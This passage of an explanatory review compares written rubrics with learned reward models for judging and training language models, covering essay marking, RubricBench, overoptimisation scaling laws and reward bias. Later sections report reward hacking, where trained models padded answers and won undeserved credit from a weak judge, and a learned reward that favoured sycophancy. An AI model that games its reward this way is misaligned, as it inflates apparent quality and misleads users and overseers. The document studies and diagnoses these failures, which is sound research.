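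The full model also predicts acceptance less accurately than reviewers do. The average recommendation from half of a paper's reviewers predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.777 for the full model, which reads the text. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because the people who decide have read those reviews. Still, reviewers evidently see things in papers that the full model doesn't, and the 61% doesn't account for them.

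The researchers ruled out several other explanations and call what remains a gap, without claiming to have measured tacit knowledge. The gap may include both knowledge that people can't state and knowledge that a good interviewer could have drawn out of them.

The gap affects which texts rank first. The researchers took groups of texts from which people had chosen, and compared the criteria's top-ranked text with the full model's. When the two differed, people's choice matched the full model's 4.4 times as often as the criteria's for citations, and 1.5 times as often for story votes. The full model did better in 13 of 16 tasks.

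They also compared the criteria with the full model on stories written by language models. For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria favoured a scene between a master and an apprentice that had plenty of dialogue and scored full marks for escalation and payoff, but zero for voice. The full model favoured a quiet first-person account with no dialogue. In general, the criteria ranked the full model's top story higher than the full model ranked the criteria's top story. No readers judged these stories, so either model could be wrong.

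### Marking essays

Schools have faced a version of this problem for much longer. Teachers can mark each essay against a rubric, or they can use comparative judgement, in which they look at two essays at a time and say which is better. A statistical model such as Bradley-Terry then turns many of these decisions into a score for each essay.

The education researcher Royce Sadler argued in 2009 that criteria fixed in advance can distort grading. A marker may find an essay excellent overall but not outstanding on the listed criteria, or notice a fault the list doesn't mention, and then has to choose between the rubric and her own judgement. Spangher and colleagues cite work by Bloxham and colleagues (2011) suggesting that some university markers decide on a grade first and then use the criteria to justify it. Spangher and colleagues also describe food-safety inspectors who applied the same written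 code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Reviewing each other's work reduced the inspectors' disagreement, but adding rules did not.

AI judges can now take part in comparative judgement. No More Marking, a British company, has used a mixture of teachers and AI to judge nearly half a million pieces of writing by pupils aged 5 to 16, according to its *Solving marking at scale!* (2026). It recommends that AI make 90% of the decisions and teachers the other 10%, which is enough for a teacher to see every piece twice. For 2025–26, the company reports that its AI agreed with 82% to 83% of human decisions.

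Teachers don't always agree with each other either. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could revolutionise assessment* describes an earlier trial with 5,251 pupils in which the AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 human decisions. In the previous assessment of the same age group, teachers had agreed with each other 87% of the time. The AI, which had no rubric to mark against, therefore agreed with teachers nearly as often as they agreed with each other. Some of the disagreement may have come from the teachers' own mistakes, since Research Schools Network's *Why teachers are embracing No More Marking's AI tool* reports that the largest errors came from human bias, particularly about handwriting.

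These results, which come mostly from the company that sells the system, show that comparisons can work at scale, but not that they work better than rubrics. Testing that would require marking the same essays both ways and checking both sets of marks against an independent measure, such as the pupils' later work.

AI judges also seem to do less well when an essay's content matters more. Research Schools Network reports that their agreement with teachers fell to 77% in a history trial. The University of Cambridge (2026) reports that AI models marked 761 undergraduate psychology essays consistently, but gave higher marks for style than for the substance of an argument and marked brilliant work too low. It also reports that the models' marks were much closer to each other than to those of human markers. Agreement between several AI judges is therefore poor evidence that their marks reflect what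 an expert values.

### AI judges and expert writing

In *Towards RL for Superhuman Text* (September 2026), Weston, Kulikov and Saha at Meta found a similar preference for polish when AI judges compared expert writing with an AI imitation. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), the researchers removed a section, such as the introduction or conclusion, from a published computer science paper and asked a language model to write a replacement of about the same length. A judge model then compared the replacement with the original in both orders.

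The judges preferred the AI version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged. The researchers then had GPT-5.6 write a rubric for each task, and the AI version scored higher every time with these rubrics. The rubrics tended to reward breadth and fluency, and to penalise human authors for deliberate omissions. An expert may leave a topic out of an introduction because it belongs later in the paper, but a checklist that includes the topic counts it as missing.

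The researchers fixed much of this problem by revising the instructions for producing rubrics. They revised them over seven rounds, using sections from eight papers, and tested the results on five others. On the test papers, the human sections initially scored 4.2 points below the AI sections but ended up 2.76 points above them. So at least some of what distinguished the experts' writing could be put into words that a judge model could use.

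The test assumes that the published section is better. The human judgements that Novaknown reports don't settle whether it is, because they compared a trained model with an untrained one. The researchers also revised the instructions until human writing won, so the resulting rubrics may partly reward signs that a human wrote the text, whether or not those signs make it better. Including weak human-written sections would help check whether the rubrics still favour them.

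### Rubrics written by people and by models

If a model's rubric fails, a person might still be able to write a good one. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,147 pairs of answers to requests about coding, science, safety and everyday matters. For each request, two annotators independently wrote short lists of yes-or-no criteria, and a senior reviewer merged them. The annotators saw only the request, so they couldn't tailor their criteria to the answers. Judge models then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, or with the human-written one. The table shows how often three of these judges picked the answer that people preferred.

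| Judge model | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Seven judge models scored 22 to 28 percentage points higher with human rubrics than with their own. Having the models write more rubrics didn't help, but adding even a few human criteria did. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with only two human criteria per request, compared with 58.0% with its own full rubric.

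One request read "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", with no interest rate. The human rubric rewarded an answer that asked for the rate. The model's rubric rewarded correct arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed a rate of 3%. In another case, a user wanted code that would convert every possible database query from one language to another. The human rubric required the answer to say that this was unrealistic, while the model's rubric required particular software libraries the user had never mentioned.

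In both cases, the request didn't state what the person needed, but the annotators worked it out and wrote it down, before seeing any answers, as criteria that another reader could apply. This supports the reply that people with suitable training can often state what matters, at least for requests like these.

The size of the difference is harder to generalise because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs. In many of them, the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, which is why some judges without a rubric did worse than chance. On ordinary pairs, the models' own rubrics would probably do better. Even with human rubrics, the judges chose wrongly about 15% of the time. Sometimes a judge noted that an answer had failed an essential criterion but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better.

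*RubricRAG* (2026) also found that model-written rubrics capture some of the general intent of the physicians' criteria in HealthBench but miss detailed clinical criteria. Models wrote rubrics closer to the physicians' when they were given the rubrics for similar questions.

Rubrics written by people also need careful work. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) describe in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* how experts write criteria at their company, Surge AI. The expert reads several answers and restates what the user wants and why before drafting the rubric. She checks that a judge model agrees with her about a sample answer, then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the judge counted "his heart" as alliteration, so the expert had to explain that she meant the repetition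 of stressed opening consonants.

These findings suggest that Spangher and colleagues may have underestimated what written criteria can capture, since no expert wrote criteria for their tasks. But the 22 to 28 points can't simply be added to their results. Zhang and colleagues' models wrote rubrics from the request alone, whereas Spangher and colleagues' algorithms had access to thousands of texts along with people's choices. A request also usually has a purpose that a careful reader can infer, while a forum's taste in stories may not have one. Researchers could test how much of the gap for stories is tacit by giving experienced fiction editors a few hundred of the Reddit stories with their votes, letting them revise a rubric as they read, and checking whether the rubric beats 0.665 on stories the editors haven't seen.

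## How written and learned rewards hold up in training

A reward that predicts people's choices well can still be a poor guide for training an agent. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared two learned reward models with a judge model that worked through a checklist. On a set of difficult chat questions, the better reward model picked the preferred answer 89.9% of the time, against 80.7% for the checklist, but the reward models were generally less useful for training.

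Tests like this one use answers that already exist. Training changes the agent until it finds answers that score highly, and some of these score highly only because the reward overrates them. The harder the agent searches, the more of these overrated answers it finds.

### Overoptimised reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge a model at every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model's answers for a proxy's score and tracked how the gold score changed.

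They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. To measure how far the optimisation had gone, they used the KL divergence, which is zero at the start and grows as the probabilities of different answers move away from the original model's. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

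best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α is how quickly the answers improve at first, and β is how quickly the proxy's mistakes reduce that improvement. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = 2, when the proxy chooses among about 150 answers. With 60,000 answers, a third of the gain is lost. With 24 million, the chosen answer is no better than one picked at random, even though the proxy's score has kept rising. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

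Larger proxies and those trained on more comparisons did better, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. The researchers also tried penalising the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. This had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early, though they warned that the result might depend on their settings. It is disappointing for anyone who hopes to make up for a bad reward by keeping the agent close to its original behaviour.

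Random error in the proxy can't explain these curves. If the proxy's score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the gold score would keep rising, half as fast as the proxy's. A falling gold score means that the proxy makes systematic errors about the answers that training finds.

The gold model was a neural network of the same type as the proxies, so such networks can represent its kind of preferences. Tacit preferences therefore played no part in the failure. A learned reward can fail simply because it is trained on a limited number of comparisons and uses a smaller network.

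Later research has found the same problem in newer systems. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve for methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model to exploit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the attainable gain depends on the number of comparisons, which Gao and colleagues had not managed to describe cleanly. If training may use a KL divergence of at most K, and the reward comes from M comparisons, the gain in true reward is at most

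σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a request. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the agent can beat the average only by choosing among answers it has information about. The best of N random answers improves very slowly as N grows. If every answer were relevant, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise the limit only from 3.9σ to 5.4σ.

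The proof assumes that the quality of one answer can't be inferred from the quality of any other, which is untrue of real writing. But the formula also fit experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation. It implies that a designer should limit how far the agent moves from its starting point, with the limit set roughly by the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Beyond that limit, the agent may optimise the reward model's mistakes.

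*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that reward errors matter most among the highest-scoring answers, because training pushes a model towards them. The reward therefore has to score excellent answers above merely good ones. The paper proposes rubrics because they exclude irrelevant features of an answer from the score by design. However, they also exclude any relevant feature that nobody wrote down.

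### Misleading cues

Some of a reward model's mistakes follow a pattern. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures how much reward models respond to length, the number of paragraphs, words repeated from the question, exclamation marks and bold type. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) adds overconfidence, invented supporting details and redundant white space, and notes that leading reward models still have such biases. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests five reward models for a bias toward answers that agree with the user and finds it in all of them, although the four newer ones do much better than the oldest.

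Reward models generally give longer answers higher scores, but *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that standard reward models gave them lower scores on mathematical problems.

Suppose people compare clips of car trips, and the cars that gave cyclists plenty of room also happened to drive slowly. A reward model trained on these comparisons may learn to reward slow driving. It will still predict people's choices among similar clips, so a test on new comparisons won't reveal the mistake. The mistake will show up once a car is trained on this reward and drives very slowly even on an empty road.

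The cues often come from the people who made the comparisons. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that people tended to choose the longer answers in preference datasets. Some of those answers were presumably better because they were longer, but a reward model can't distinguish readers who wanted more detail from those who were simply impressed by length.

Designers can correct a reward for a known cue, but a model trained on that reward may come to rely on another cue. In the research on training directly from comparisons, correcting for length did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

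Written features make such a cue easier to see. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward that scores answers on written criteria and learns the weights from preferences. The preferences came from a language model following Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. Although the constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, the learned weight on sycophancy was positive. This fault appeared as a single number with the wrong sign, whereas in an ordinary reward model it would be spread across a huge number of parameters. Penalising sycophancy made the reward less sensitive to the opinions users had stated. This remedy works only for faults that someone has thought to include as criteria.

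### Gains from training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues work at Scale AI, which sells training data, so they have a commercial interest in rubrics being useful. In their main experiments, they trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on scores from machine-written rubrics for about 20,000 prompts in medicine and as many in science. This improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, compared with training on a judge model's plain rating from 1 to 10.

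They also trained on HealthBench's own prompts and tested the model on 1,000 that they had held back:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Machine-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

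The physicians' rubrics did no better than those a language model wrote from a good answer, so most of what the physicians contributed could apparently be recovered from one such answer. Model-written rubrics were worse without a reference answer. This is consistent with RubricBench, where models wrote rubrics from the request alone, and people's rubrics were far better than the models' at picking the preferred answer.

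HealthBench scores answers against rubrics, so it tends to favour a model trained with rubrics. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the results. The gain on multiple-choice questions is smaller but harder to dismiss, because those questions have right answers. None of the experiments included a reward model trained on people's comparisons, so they can't show whether rubrics beat learned rewards.

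Mehta and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on about 900 prompts, each with 10 to 40 criteria from experts. Their company, Surge AI, sells expert-written data of this kind. On prompts the model had not seen, the share of criteria it met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, almost equal to the 73.9% of a model about 60 times its size without this training. On two tests that other groups had written, its pass rate rose from 28.2% to 36.6% and from 41.1% to 51.2%. Every training prompt was a single message, yet some of the largest gains were in long conversations, where the model's score for remembering earlier instructions rose from 23.6% to 45.7%.

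They report similar results for agents. A much larger model, GLM 4.6, was trained on customer support tasks in a simulated company, with rubrics as the reward. It then completed 36.8% of new tasks there, up from 25.4%. Its success rate on an unrelated test of long tasks with software tools rose from 18.8% to 25.6%.

These are substantial gains, and the results on outside tests make it unlikely that the models had only learned to score well with one judge. However, the 4-billion-parameter result comes from a single training run. To check for reward hacking, the researchers read a sample of answers from before and after training and saw no systematic decline in quality, but they did not ask independent readers to compare the answers blind.

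### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026), also from Scale AI, reports a more searching test. Three of its six authors had worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with machine-generated rubrics. The judge model that decided which criteria each answer met was GPT-4o-mini, a weak one, in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B, a strong one, in others. A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the verdicts but had no influence on training. On answers from before training, the strong judge agreed with the panel about 92% of the time, compared with 83% in medicine and 76% in science for the weak judge.

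Under the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria the model had just started to get credit for and measured how often all three panel members rejected that credit. This share climbed from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end, most of the model's apparent progress was undeserved credit. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, followed the same pattern. Under the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

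The judges made three kinds of mistakes, in roughly equal numbers. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, they credited things the answer had only implied, and they accepted a related point in place of the one required. For example, if a criterion required the answer to tell a parent when to take a feverish child to a doctor and explain why, a judge might give full credit to an answer that left out the explanation. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

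HealthBench confirmed that training against a weak judge eventually hurts performance. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the medical model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost a quarter of that gain by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level. Gunjal and colleagues' gains with GPT-4o-mini may therefore be real, but may also depend on when training stopped.

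The designer could look for the right time to stop training without using a panel. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the model its rubric, had it write answers, and then measured how probable the model made those answers without the rubric. This probability stopped rising at about the same time as the panel's score. In the same experiment, showing the untrained medical model the criteria raised its panel score from 0.25 to 0.75, far more than training did. The model could already meet most of the criteria, but it couldn't predict what they would be.

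A strong judge solved only part of the problem. The researchers took the medical model trained under the strong judge and had the panel compare its answers with the untrained model's. With the rubric in hand, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, were as follows:

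| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The science model trained under the strong judge did better, but when GPT-5.4 judged without the rubric, it preferred that model's answers to the untrained model's only 37.6% of the time.

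The rubrics probably explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what they rewarded. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X", had 90.2% of the weight, while those that reward it for avoiding something, such as false statements or invented details, had 8.6%. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind to 42.5%, but its score on the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. A longer answer has more chances to include what the rubric rewards, and usually loses no points for padding.

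Longer answers also contained more false claims. But when the model met more of the inclusion criteria on a given prompt, the proportion of its claims that were false hardly changed, so it seems to have become wordier rather than less accurate.

Physicians' rubrics also favor inclusion, though less strongly. In HealthBench, 76.1% of the weight rewards including something and 22.5% rewards avoiding something. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the same trained model on HealthBench prompts, counting only the prompts on which the panel reached a majority verdict both with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained model on 68% of these prompts when it used the physicians' rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 57% when it didn't. The disagreement is much smaller here, which suggests that criteria about what to avoid do help. However, the physicians' rubrics were used only to grade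 this model, not to train it, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would learn from training on them under a strong judge.

The comparison has a problem that matters to both sides of the dispute, because the judges without the rubric still had written instructions. These named the first five qualities in the table and described what each score meant. Two of the five, conciseness and relevance, penalise padding directly. The correctness scale counts false claims regardless of how many true ones surround them, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. Every judge was also a language model. The researchers had checked the panel against human experts on individual criteria but not on which answer was better overall, and nobody has shown that physicians would prefer the untrained model's answers.

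If the panel was right, the rubrics failed much as the theorem about omitted attributes predicts. The model sacrificed conciseness, which the rubrics barely rewarded, for coverage, which they rewarded heavily. This still isn't good evidence for tacit preferences, because the panel needed only a few lines of general instructions to notice the padding, and "don't pad the answer" is easy to say. Mahmoud and colleagues come closer to the tacit view when they argue that an expert can list the facts an answer should contain, but can hardly list every way in which it might be misleading, bloated or overconfident. She would recognise most of these faults if she saw them.

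Viswanathan and colleagues ran into the same problem and partly fixed it. In their early experiments, models sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers added to every checklist a criterion requiring a direct response without off-topic material, and gave it the maximum weight.

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, sorted the criteria for chat prompts into five groups, including factual reliability and communication style. As the total score rose in training, scores for conciseness fell. They then changed the reward so that it compared answers to the same prompt within each group and counted every group equally, however many criteria it contained. Late in training, the model averaged 72.5 with this change and 67.4 without it on Arena-Hard, a test in which a judge model compares answers. By the end, its answers were about 13%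 shorter. The details of the change mattered, because simply averaging the five groups' raw scores gave only 64.8.

### Written and learned rewards compared

Viswanathan and colleagues trained the same model in the same way on both kinds of reward. A larger language model wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 instructions from real users, usually after seeing several answers of varying quality and listing how they might fail. The model being trained then wrote two answers to each instruction. The researchers used either the checklist or a reward model to pick the better answer, and trained the model to prefer it. The reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, were well regarded and publicly available.

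| Test | Before training | Checklists | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 | 70.4 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 50.8 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 36.2 | 44.8 | 37.6 |

The checklists improved the model on all of these tests and on a fifth, IFEval, where both reward models lowered its average score. This result is the basis for the paper's title. But FollowBench, InFoBench and IFEval measure whether an answer satisfies explicit requirements, which is what a checklist rewards. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which compare answers as a whole, Skywork did slightly better than the checklists on one and much better on the other, and its lead on AlpacaEval remained after a correction for length.

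The checklists themselves made a difference. When the same judge model rated answers in the same way but without a checklist, training lowered the AlpacaEval score to 28.8, below its starting point. However, neither the checklists nor the reward models they were compared with came directly from human experts. No person wrote the checklists, and the reward models were trained on other people's data on other prompts.

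Xia and colleagues made a similar comparison in October 2026 and found that the learned reward did clearly better. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on chat prompts using a rubric, a newer Skywork reward model, or both. The figures below are average Arena-Hard scores late in training, when reward hacking usually appears.

| Reward | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 61.8 |
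| Rubric | 67.4 |
| Learned reward model | 77.1 |
| Sum of the two | 78.1 |
| Rubric plus what it can't predict in the learned score | 79.6 |

The learned reward also held up better over time. Its average score late in training was about 1 point below its best, compared with more than 3 points below for the rubric.

The last row uses an idea much like the one behind Spangher and colleagues' articulability gap. For each answer, the researchers removed the part of the learned score that the rubric scores already explained. They rewarded the model for its rubric scores and for the remainder, after adjusting the two so that they didn't overlap. The remainder was useful, so the learned reward evidently contained something that these rubrics had missed. What they missed wasn't necessarily tacit, because the rubrics were machine-written and covered between two and five of the groups on any one prompt.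 A better author might have filled many of the gaps.

Arena-Hard also relies on a judge model, which may reward some of the same traits as Skywork. The comparison covers only chat, because Xia and colleagues had no suitable reward model for medicine or science. Learned rewards have a practical weakness in expert fields because somebody first has to collect the experts' comparisons.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* compared hand-tuned and learned numerical reward weights in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft task. Agents trained on hand-tuned weights reached the pad 20% of the time, or 63% when the practitioners could see the alignment coefficient, which measures how closely their weights matched an expert's choices. When a program learned the eight weights from the expert's comparisons, agents reached the pad 50% of the time with the usual Bradley-Terry method and 70%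 with a new method based on the coefficient. The new method clearly beat unaided tuning, but the study was too small to show whether it was better than tuning with the coefficient or the Bradley-Terry method.

The program learned from all 148 of the expert's comparisons, while the practitioners saw 15. The practitioners were also trying to match someone else's preferences, which is harder than stating their own. Agents trained on the simulator's default reward, which is also hand-written, landed on the pad every time, so somebody had evidently found weights that worked.

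In the same paper, learned rewards also fell well short of a known one in a simulation of a hopping robot. Agents trained on people's preferences scored about 1,000 on the simulator's own measure, while agents trained directly on that measure scored about 2,500. But in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the new method improved on the hand-set default. It raised the weight on progress along the track from 1 to 7, and the average best lap fell from 276 seconds to 271. The preferences in that experiment came from lap times rather than from people.

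None of these studies has the same experts supply both a written reward and comparisons, at equal cost, and then judge the agents trained on each. A difference between the two rewards may therefore only reflect who supplied them, how much data each had, or which judge model did the grading. A fair comparison would be expensive but simple to design. Twenty physicians might each spend ten hours choosing between answers to medical questions, then ten hours writing and correcting rubrics for similar questions. The choices would come first so that giving reasons doesn't alter them. The researchers would train one copy of a model on each reward and a third on both. The physicians, along with colleagues who hadn't written rubrics, would then compare the models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. They would need to do this at several points in training, because Mahmoud and colleagues'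 weak-judge model would have looked like a success if checked only at step 200.
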